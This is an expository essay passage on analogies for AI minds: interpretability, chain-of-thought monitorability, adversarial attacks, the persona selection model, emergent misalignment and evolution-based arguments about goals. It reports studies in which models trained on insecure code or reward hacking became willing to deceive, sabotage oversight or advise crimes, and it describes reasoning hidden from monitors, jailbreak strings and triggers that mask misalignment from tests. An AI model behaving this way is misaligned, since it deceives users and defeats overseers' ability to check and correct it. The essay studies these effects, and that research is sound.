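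This circuit never carries a 1. It doesn't need to, because the approximate path puts the sum near 92, which is enough to rule out 85, the answer someone would get by forgetting to carry. The approximate path only has to be accurate to within about five. A likely reason the circuit works this way is that the model had to produce the answer in a single pass through its layers, where two short calculations side by side fit more easily than a longer one done in order.

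To check the two paths, the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, which weakened the last-digit path but hardly changed the approximate one. The feature for a 6 and a 9 also became active in text with no explicit sum, for instance where the model was predicting a journal article's publication year from the volume number. Gradient descent had apparently produced a general component and applied it wherever that lowered the loss.

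When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the circuit had worked differently. The model learned to add because that helped it predict numbers, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in pre-training rewards the model for making its explanations match how it adds.

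People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and none gave its position as a reason. A model's false account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it has an alien mind. Researchers still have good reason not to rely on a model's explanation of how it reached an answer, just as psychologists learned not to rely on people's.

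The circuit itself isn't very alien either, since someone checking a restaurant bill might also estimate the total and look at the last digit. A small network studied by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, is a better example of a strange method. They trained it to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network learned to treat each number *a* as an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and to combine the angles with a formula from trigonometry:

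cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Schools don't teach this method of addition, but once the researchers had traced it, they could write it on one line and prove that it works. An unfamiliar method can still be understood, at least in a network small enough to take apart.

The prediction that models would use alien methods has held in part. Models do some things in ways that people normally don't, but when they plan a rhyme before writing the line, they work much as a poet does. Researchers have traced only a small number of circuits, mostly for simple tasks, so they can't yet say whether alien or humanlike methods are more common.

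### Reasoning that models don't write down

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, made AI's methods look much less alien. Before answering, these models work through a problem in a written chain of thought, usually in a human language. Developers can read it or have another model check it for signs of trouble. Pachocki explains that OpenAI has tried not to train its models on how this text looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

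This advantage is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. After the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the model could solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning", The Stack reported. He added that the model had greater control over what appeared in its reasoning.

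In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when pre-training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also improve this ability. They found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

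*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough idea of the size of the change. It measures how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of getting right when it answers immediately. The figure was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and is probably between 15 and 40 minutes for Astra. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Without the added sets, the estimate for short-answer tasks would have been 2.5 hours instead of 19 minutes. The improvement is clearer than the exact figure, since accuracy on competition mathematics without written reasoning rose from 39% to 77%.

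The same researchers had earlier used results up to April 2026 to forecast that this figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra probably passed that mark within months. This fits Wiblin's octopus analogy, which predicts that people who study today's models will misjudge their successors.

Unwritten reasoning isn't necessarily alien, since a strong chess player often sees a good move without putting any reasons into words. But if more of a model's work happens inside the network, people who want to know how it reached an answer will depend more on the kind of tracing that revealed the addition circuit, and such tracing is still slow and incomplete.

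### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

The evidence that networks make alien mistakes is older and stronger. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the image by an amount too small for a person to see, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An input altered to make a network fail is called an adversarial input.

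The method resembles gradient descent in reverse. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so that the loss rises:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∂L/∂*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that make up the image, and ε is the small amount by which each number changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007.

A simplified example shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers, and the network multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products. If each number changes by 0.007 and every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shifts by 150,000 × 0.007 × 0.01, or 10.5, which could easily change the classification. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by only about 0.03. That is why networks can tolerate ordinary noise but fail when someone chooses the noise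 carefully.

The mistakes networks make on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them, seem to be more than a defect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture that looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version of the experiment it got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The training labels looked random to a person, so the new network must have learned from patterns that people don't see but that help to distinguish cats from dogs. The prediction that a model's concepts would differ from ours therefore also held for image classifiers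 of that period.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that pictures altered to fool models could also influence people's answers when shown for less than a tenth of a second. People who have time to look are much harder to fool.

Being very good at a task doesn't prevent such failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, yet it lost to human amateurs. Language models have similar weaknesses. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found strings of apparent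 gibberish that made chatbots comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

All these cases involve someone looking for a weakness. To learn whether models make strange mistakes without an attacker, researchers need ordinary questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 of them. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model can't pass with one lucky answer.

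The best models can usually solve these problems, but they don't do so every time. The five best of the 18 models fell from about 97% on a single try to about 86% when they had to be right consistently, though given four chances they solved at least one problem in every family. Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. On the stricter test, the best model reached 92.4% and the weakest scored 18.6%.

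Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. This fits the idea that a language model is most like us where it could learn the concepts from human writing. People have explained arithmetic in print many times, but they rarely write down visual details such as which mugs are steaming.

The exam is a biased sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and the choice of questions guarantees some of the strangeness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful check because it requires evidence, independent of how models perform, that people can solve its questions. Its 2,876 questions about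 images cover tasks from reading text to tracking objects, and it also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

The alien analogy predicted that models would make mistakes people wouldn't, and they do. The best models now make these mistakes rarely, but still in places where we wouldn't expect them from a person with similar abilities. We can safely assume that a person who can follow an advanced proof can also count coffee mugs, but we have to test a model on both.

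## Actors and characters: how a narrow lesson changes the whole assistant

A network that has learned to predict human writing has also learned how different kinds of people write, from patient teachers to swindlers. Some researchers therefore compare a language model to an actor or an author, and the assistant people talk to to one of its characters. Unlike the alien analogy, this one leads to definite predictions about motives. The assistant's traits should be ones found in people or fictional characters, and training that changes one trait should also change the others that usually go with it.

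### From simulators to the persona selection model

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described networks trained on text as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. The next year Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbot conversations as role play. Yudkowsky uses a similar analogy, the unseen actress, to warn that a model may play a kind assistant convincingly without being kind, just as a sober actress may play a drunk.

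In February 2026, Marks and colleagues stated the idea carefully and named it the persona selection model, though they don't claim to have originated it. The model has two main claims. First, during pre-training a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Second, post-training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. If both claims are right, people can largely predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

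The pre-training objective is one reason to believe the first claim. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To predict what David will say in his reference, a network has to represent what he wants and what Linda doesn't know.

The second claim is only approximate. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, some more probable than others, and the text of a conversation narrows the range further. Post-training can also teach abilities that no character in the corpus had, such as calling a particular software tool in the required format.

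### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If training rewards a certain answer, characters who would have given that answer become more probable, and characters who wouldn't have become less so. In symbols,

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

The first term on the right is the character's weight before training, and the second is the chance that this character would give the answer.

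Suppose a network gives weight to three possible versions of the Assistant. It is then trained on text in which the Assistant inserts a security hole into a program when nobody asked for one.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing the insecure code | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | about 10% |
| Careless | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 | about 40% |
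| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | about 50% |

The products add up to 0.00995, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The malicious character began as the least likely and ends as the most likely. That character would also lie or give dangerous advice, so a lesson that was only about code has made the Assistant more likely to do both.

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class. All three characters would probably comply, say with a chance of 0.9 each. The products are then 0.855, 0.036 and 0.009, and dividing by their total of 0.9 gives 95%, 4% and 1% again. The weights don't change, because the same code no longer distinguishes the careful character from the malicious one.

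### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues had already found both effects in 2025. They trained models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, and that it did not arise when the training code was secure or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

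The educational version is the more informative control, because if the insecure code alone had damaged the models, the reason for requesting it should have made no difference.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each time they found broad misalignment, so the effect is not limited to training on code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. This fits the persona account, because cartoonish advice, such as never to see a doctor, could also come from a character who is joking. Models trained on the cartoonish answers did give more absurd or satirical replies.

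The same researchers got the effect by training a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they inferred that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. The model's new role, such as a "bad boy" persona, sometimes appeared by name in its written reasoning.

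Marks and colleagues describe stranger cases that don't involve malice. A model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. The training may have had this effect because someone who uses those names probably lived then.

The size of these effects shows that the formula describes training only loosely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. In the invented example, a second insecure answer would raise the probability of the malicious character from 50% to 86%, and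 thousands would make it almost certain. A malicious character needn't misbehave in every answer, but the formula is still safer for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and 120 examples were enough to remove nearly all the misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the bad lessons had been about code. We would expect this if a little training can switch the model back to a character it already had.

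### Finding characters inside the network

If training selects from existing characters, traces of them should be visible in the network before the harmful lesson. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces by comparing the features active in GPT-4o before and after training on bad data. They narrowed 2.1 million features to the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then turned each one up in the original model to see whether that made it misbehave. They identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

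The researchers called the strongest of the ten features the toxic persona feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made normal GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their bad answers. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. The researchers had identified all ten from pre-training text, so the bad lessons can't have created them.

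Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. One in Google's Gemma 3 responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their harmful training had produced. In three of the models, they also tested features chosen at random from those that had shifted most, and these almost never had such an effect.

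They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. Training on these texts mostly made the models incoherent rather than villainous, even when the researchers cleaned up the documents and presented them as replies to questions. This suggests that exposure to such characters isn't enough. But when the models were trained on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same documents, up to 10% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 4% for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the successful training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. But they couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference, and the persona account doesn't obviously predict that style should matter.

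A simpler way to find a trait starts from a description of it in words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers extract a persona vector. They collect the network's internal activity when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding a multiple of *v* to the network's activity as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, found that the same vectors account for changes of character caused by either a prompt or further training. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting and training work in similar ways, as the formula implies.

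In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity as they answered the same 240 questions in each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant. Evaluators and reviewers were at the end nearest the assistant, and bards and ghosts were at the other.

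To see where this axis came from, the researchers applied it to two networks that had only been pre-trained. Pushing these networks towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often in religious terms. So the Assistant seems to have grown out of helpful human characters, as the persona account requires, and to have acquired its identity as an AI only later.

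Post-training holds the model only loosely in that position. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They drifted away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a drifting model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end and more common further away, although distance from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from it. When Lu and colleagues kept the activity within its normal range, harmful responses to prompts that assigned a dangerous role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The comparison with a hand-reared chimpanzee raised the question of whether post-training replaces a network's earlier dispositions or only hides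 them. These results help to answer it, since many of the other characters are still there, at least in these models.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Praising a child for bullying teaches bullying, but praising the child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Marks and colleagues use this comparison to explain inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and removes the request before anyone uses the model.

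Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, so it had learned only one of the two habits even though they always appeared together in training.

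Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment removed nearly all the broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The wording had to describe the problem. A prompt that said only that the model writes code for users gave no protection, while a similar one that mentioned subtle errors in the code did.

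The persona account has trouble with one of the three datasets, which contained nothing malicious. Its answers expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on them also produced some misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow treats these answers as ill-intentioned. A sneering character might give such answers, but one could probably imagine a character to fit almost any result.

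Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that needs no characters. Gradient descent changes the weights less when the network already gives the answer a high probability, and a prompt that describes the behaviour raises that probability. The two explanations overlap, since in both the prompt works by changing what the network predicts. Both also imply that a prompt will protect better if it reliably produces the behaviour before training, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites Wichers and colleagues as having found this. In its own tests, ordinary prompts often failed to produce bad medical advice, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

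The protection isn't complete. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models with certain prompts, including a short one about the kind of code the model writes, even though it asked for nothing malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a trigger appears. This is consistent with the persona account, in which the prompt is further evidence about which character is speaking, so developers can't safely conclude from a clean test that the bad character is gone.

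### When a model learns to cheat

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately taught a model to give bad answers. A developer is more likely to do this by accident, by rewarding a model when it cheats. A model asked to write a program might make it exit before the tests run, so that no test can fail.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real reinforcement learning. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this spread, although the model still cheated.

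Wang and colleagues had found a milder effect. After their models learned to cheat on real coding problems, they gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more. The toxic persona feature also became more active. The two studies used different models and tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the cheating itself.

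One inoculation prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this will help the developers find weak tests, and adds that cheating is "considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The study also found that training on synthetic documents did not protect models in the way that inoculation prompts did. This is a difficulty for Marks and colleagues, who argue that a network can learn about the Assistant from statements as well as from examples. They have good evidence that it sometimes does. A model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so when told to be Pangolin. Perhaps beliefs learned from statements can affect which language a model uses but are too weak to change what it learns about the Assistant from being rewarded many times for cheating.

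### Stories about AI

The persona account also implies that what people write about AI could affect how AI behaves. The Assistant is an AI, and a network learns how AIs act partly from novels and films in which they turn on their makers. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example from writing about AI risk, and the model's post-training probably didn't reward it.

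Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training networks from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion pieces of text. One version used ordinary web text, and another had most discussion of AI removed. Two more had synthetic documents added, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations and behaved well in one version and badly in the other. Each network then had to choose between two actions for an AI assistant in situations of this kind.

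| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations the stories did not cover, while the effect of bad examples was small and did not carry over. Perhaps the ordinary text already depicted so many bad AIs that a few more added little.

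All four networks then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the network trained on good stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the network trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, though they also found that bad stories added in other ways had a lasting effect. The prediction that stories about AI shape an assistant's choices has held in part, much more clearly for good stories than for bad ones. These were small networks choosing between two written options, so the results are weak evidence of what a large model would do with real tools.

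### Prediction and hindsight

The simulator idea dates from 2022, but nobody seems to have used it to predict emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found the effect. The discovery helped persuade people to take the persona account seriously, so it can't also count as a successful prediction of that account.

One critic of the persona selection model argued that the model could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from poorly trained programmers who mean no harm, and if training on it had produced clumsy but friendly assistants, supporters could have cited this as the reason. In the invented example, if the careless character starts with a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.04, and the careful one's weight is reduced by the same amount, a single insecure answer leaves the careless character at 78% and the malicious one at only 19%. Nobody has measured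 the real weights, so the formula alone can't be used to predict which character will end up with the most weight.

There are two replies. The first is that the malicious character still rises from 1% to 19%, and the experiments show only an increase. The second is that the training data didn't look like ordinary mistakes, because the answers kept adding flaws for no apparent reason, such as giving every user of a computer full access to a file. Both replies are reasonable, but they are easier to make once the result is known. The nineteenth-century birdwatcher is stronger evidence for the account, because a model that kept answering as a modern person would have counted against it.

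Two later studies provide fairer tests. Tice and colleagues tested the existing hypothesis that stories about misaligned AI are self-fulfilling. Before looking inside the network, Lu and colleagues suspected that the assistant's character would correspond to a region there. Inoculation prompting is better treated as a finding explained afterwards, because Tan and colleagues first report that a prompt about malice works and then propose that it works by accounting for the apparent malice in the data. The claim that post-training draws on characters from pre-training has held in the models researchers have examined. The claim that narrow training changes the whole character has held in part, since the effect varies with the model, the data format and the prompt.

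### Whether anyone is behind the character

Yudkowsky's actress analogy is about whether fully understanding the Assistant character would be enough to predict what the system does, which the persona experiments mostly don't examine. Those experiments show that the assistant behaves like a character, but it would also do so if an actress were playing that character.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has aims of its own. At one end, the network is like the shoggoth from the drawing and has its own aims. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character as a program and has no aims, so any planning or wanting belongs to the character. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth.

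An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a company trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a character who knows the results and lies. Or, whenever someone mentions those Games, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still deceive its users, and a search for dishonest characters would miss the deception.

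The best argument for the operating-system view is that pre-training has already produced machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and gradient descent can adapt this machinery with less change than it would need to build a new agent. When Claude models receive text that isn't formatted as a conversation, they usually continue it much as a network fresh from pre-training would, with no sign of a hidden agent pursuing its own plans.

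There are exceptions. In one test, a user's message promised a harmless task about dice if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same network favored neither result by much over many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences were therefore affecting text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or that training on one character has changed all of them, and the test can't show which.

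Reinforcement learning gives the strongest reason to expect the persona account to weaken. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play Go better than any person without seeing a human game, so their goal of winning can't come from a character in their training data. Language models may acquire goals in the same way as developers do more reinforcement learning. The account already has difficulty explaining models that choose their behaviour according to what they believe a grader rewards. Marks and colleagues expect that a large increase in post-training would give such goals more opportunity to form, though they didn't notice the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. When gibberish in a prompt gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, they think the model is failing to portray its character correctly, rather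 than revealing a separate agent with its own goals. That explanation is plausible but hard to check.

No one has properly tested the prediction that a hidden agent with its own aims stands behind the character. Current models show little sign of such an agent, but a capable actress would also show little sign of herself while playing her part.

### Whether a human character suits an AI

Another objection is that assistants start out as humanlike characters but may not be able to stay that way. A person has one body, one continuous memory and one life, whereas a model can run as thousands of copies at once, and each conversation usually begins with no memory of the others. A model that takes itself to be its weights may treat their replacement as death, as a human character would, but if it takes itself to be a character that successive models share, replacement is more like growing older.

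A model that suspects a trick can say so and refuse, as a person can. But the user can then delete the last few messages and try again, knowing what made the model suspicious, and the model won't remember the first attempt. A character copied from human life would handle this badly, because no human has ever had to negotiate with someone who could undo part of the conversation.

People also form a view of themselves by reflecting on what they have done, not just by picking a personality from a fixed stock. Models that reflect more on their own situation may move away from the characters they started with, and the persona selection model gives little guidance about where they would end up. Marks and colleagues agree that an ideal assistant would need traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off. They propose writing stories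 about AIs with these traits to add to the training text. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this could help, but their networks were small and had no chance to reconsider their character over months of work.

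## Evolution and the goals that training produces

The persona account is least informative about goals that reinforcement learning might create from scratch. People who worry about such goals usually argue from human evolution. For millions of years natural selection favored those of our ancestors who passed on the most genes, yet hardly anyone today wants to pass on as many as possible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison to argue that a trained AI will also end up with goals other than those its makers trained it for.

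### The argument from fitness

The argument starts from inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Gene variants that raised fitness became more common over generations, so selection worked like a training process with fitness as the score.

The next premise is that this process did not produce creatures that want fitness. At first it could hardly have done so, because our ancestors couldn't do the abstract reasoning that connects a meal to the spread of their genes, as Soares noted in a 2022 essay. They had hunger, lust, love for their children and many other drives, which raised fitness in the conditions they lived in. When people later became able to reason about genes, they kept these drives rather than starting to pursue fitness. They invented condoms, and ice cream that is sweeter and fattier than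 anything their ancestors ate.

The last premise is that training a neural network resembles evolution in the relevant way. Gradient descent uses a score to change the weights but doesn't give the network that score as a goal, just as natural selection didn't give the brain fitness as a goal. Yudkowsky concluded in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that even hard training on a simple, exact target doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing that target in new conditions. Soares also expects the mismatch between the target and the system's goals to show when its abilities suddenly grow, which is a separate claim about timing.

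*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical review of the book, summarises it as arguing that an AI's preferences will be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail or our taste for ice cream. Once such AIs are more powerful than people, on this account, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. The review objects that no data could refute this. The objection is fair for the catastrophe, which involves systems that don't exist yet, but the earlier steps of the argument have implications for networks that researchers can study now.

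### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, thinks the first premise is a misleading shorthand. He imagines breeding peppered moths for a lighter colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for light wings, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder chooses moths by appearance, and breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 egg or sperm cells, the 120 copies of the light variant become 5,400, a fitness of 45 per original copy. The 80 copies of the dark variant become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

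But the breeder was selecting for light wings, and it would be odd to say he was selecting for fitness. The two figures only measure how strongly he favoured each variant. In nature, birds did the selecting, and the traits they favoured kept changing. Dark moths became common when soot blackened English cities, because they were harder to see, and light moths became common when the air cleared. Sotala thinks selection also favoured a long series of particular traits in humans, and that people still pursue most of what those traits made them pursue. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of people had or wanted children. Parental love has survived the invention of contraception, so the human case is mildly encouraging if training an AI to care about people is like selecting for parental love.

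One critic pointed to sperm banks. A man could father hundreds of children by donating sperm while giving up almost nothing, and anyone who understands evolution can work this out, yet very few men do it. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. Both sides accept that selection left people with drives that used to raise fitness, and with little interest in fitness itself.

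They disagree about what this implies. Sotala distinguishes a weak version of the argument, that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones by some unknown amount, from a strong version, that they will differ catastrophically by default. A defender of the analogy answered that the weak version is enough. That version requires only that an outer process shapes minds by one standard while those minds choose by another, because abstract drives can lead to completely new behaviour when circumstances change. For example, for nearly all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people wiped out smallpox, moved by the same fear of death and concern for others people had always had.

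Sotala pointed out that ancient people would have understood that motive and might have cheered. This is reassuring if the drive was good. But if training leaves an AI with a slightly wrong drive, that drive could be just as persistent, and the resulting actions might look nothing like those that developers saw in testing. So it matters a great deal how far the drive is from the intended one, and we can't predict that for AI from the single case of human history.

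### A lifetime as the training run

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to a different part of the comparison in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argues that each person's brain learns afresh in modern surroundings, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved to a city, and that people come to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. If a lifetime is the training run, people who like ice cream want what their training rewarded. Pope adds that selection couldn't discourage people from eating ice cream because there wasn't any, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. Selection could also shape the brain only indirectly, through a genome that sets up the learning process, while developers train the whole network directly.

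A critic replied in the comments on Pope's post that a child's values depend on how it learns from its surroundings, and that natural selection produced this inborn way of learning. Another reply is that training could instead correspond to evolutionary history and a conversation to a life, because a language model trains for a long period and then reads each conversation with fixed weights. Neither mapping is exact. A model's weights contain a large part of what people have written, whereas a genome doesn't contain a lifetime of facts.

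Pope's point about directness is his strongest because it is about a difference in causes. But it doesn't remove the problem that a developer may reward the wrong thing because it is easier to score. A network trained that way could learn exactly the goal that was rewarded and still have the wrong one.

### How much the score specifies

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue. Doomimir, the pessimist, calls human evolution the only example of an outer process producing general intelligence. Simplicia, the optimist, answers that selection gave very little guidance. It favored whichever genes spread, regardless of how, so the drives that emerged depended on accidents of ancestral life. She argues that pre-training leaves far less room for strange drives because it compares a network's predictions with billions of examples. She thinks the simplest network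 that predicts text well is probably just a predictor of text.

Doomimir points out that developers then put this predictor through reinforcement learning. That reply is stronger now than in 2024, because developers do much more reinforcement learning. A grader may give one number to an attempt thousands of words long, so the training signal is closer to the one natural selection provided. Simplicia answers that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things the model already does, and that developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the original predictor. If the evolution analogy holds for any part of training, it should hold best for the reinforcement learning stage.

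The two characters also discuss whether anyone could foresee the results of selection. Farmers who select the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can end up with aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive. Doomimir takes this as a warning that selection can have surprising results. Simplicia thinks it surprises only people who haven't considered what they are selecting for. She thinks an observer of early humans could have guessed that their descendants would care about sex and sugar rather than gene frequencies.

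The observer's guess contains two predictions, and one could be right while the other is wrong. The first is that a trained network will pursue things that were correlated with reward during training. The second is that it will not pursue reward itself, just as people don't pursue fitness.

### Running past the coin

The standard test of the first prediction uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it and continued to the end of the level, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before. They also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner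 of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese.

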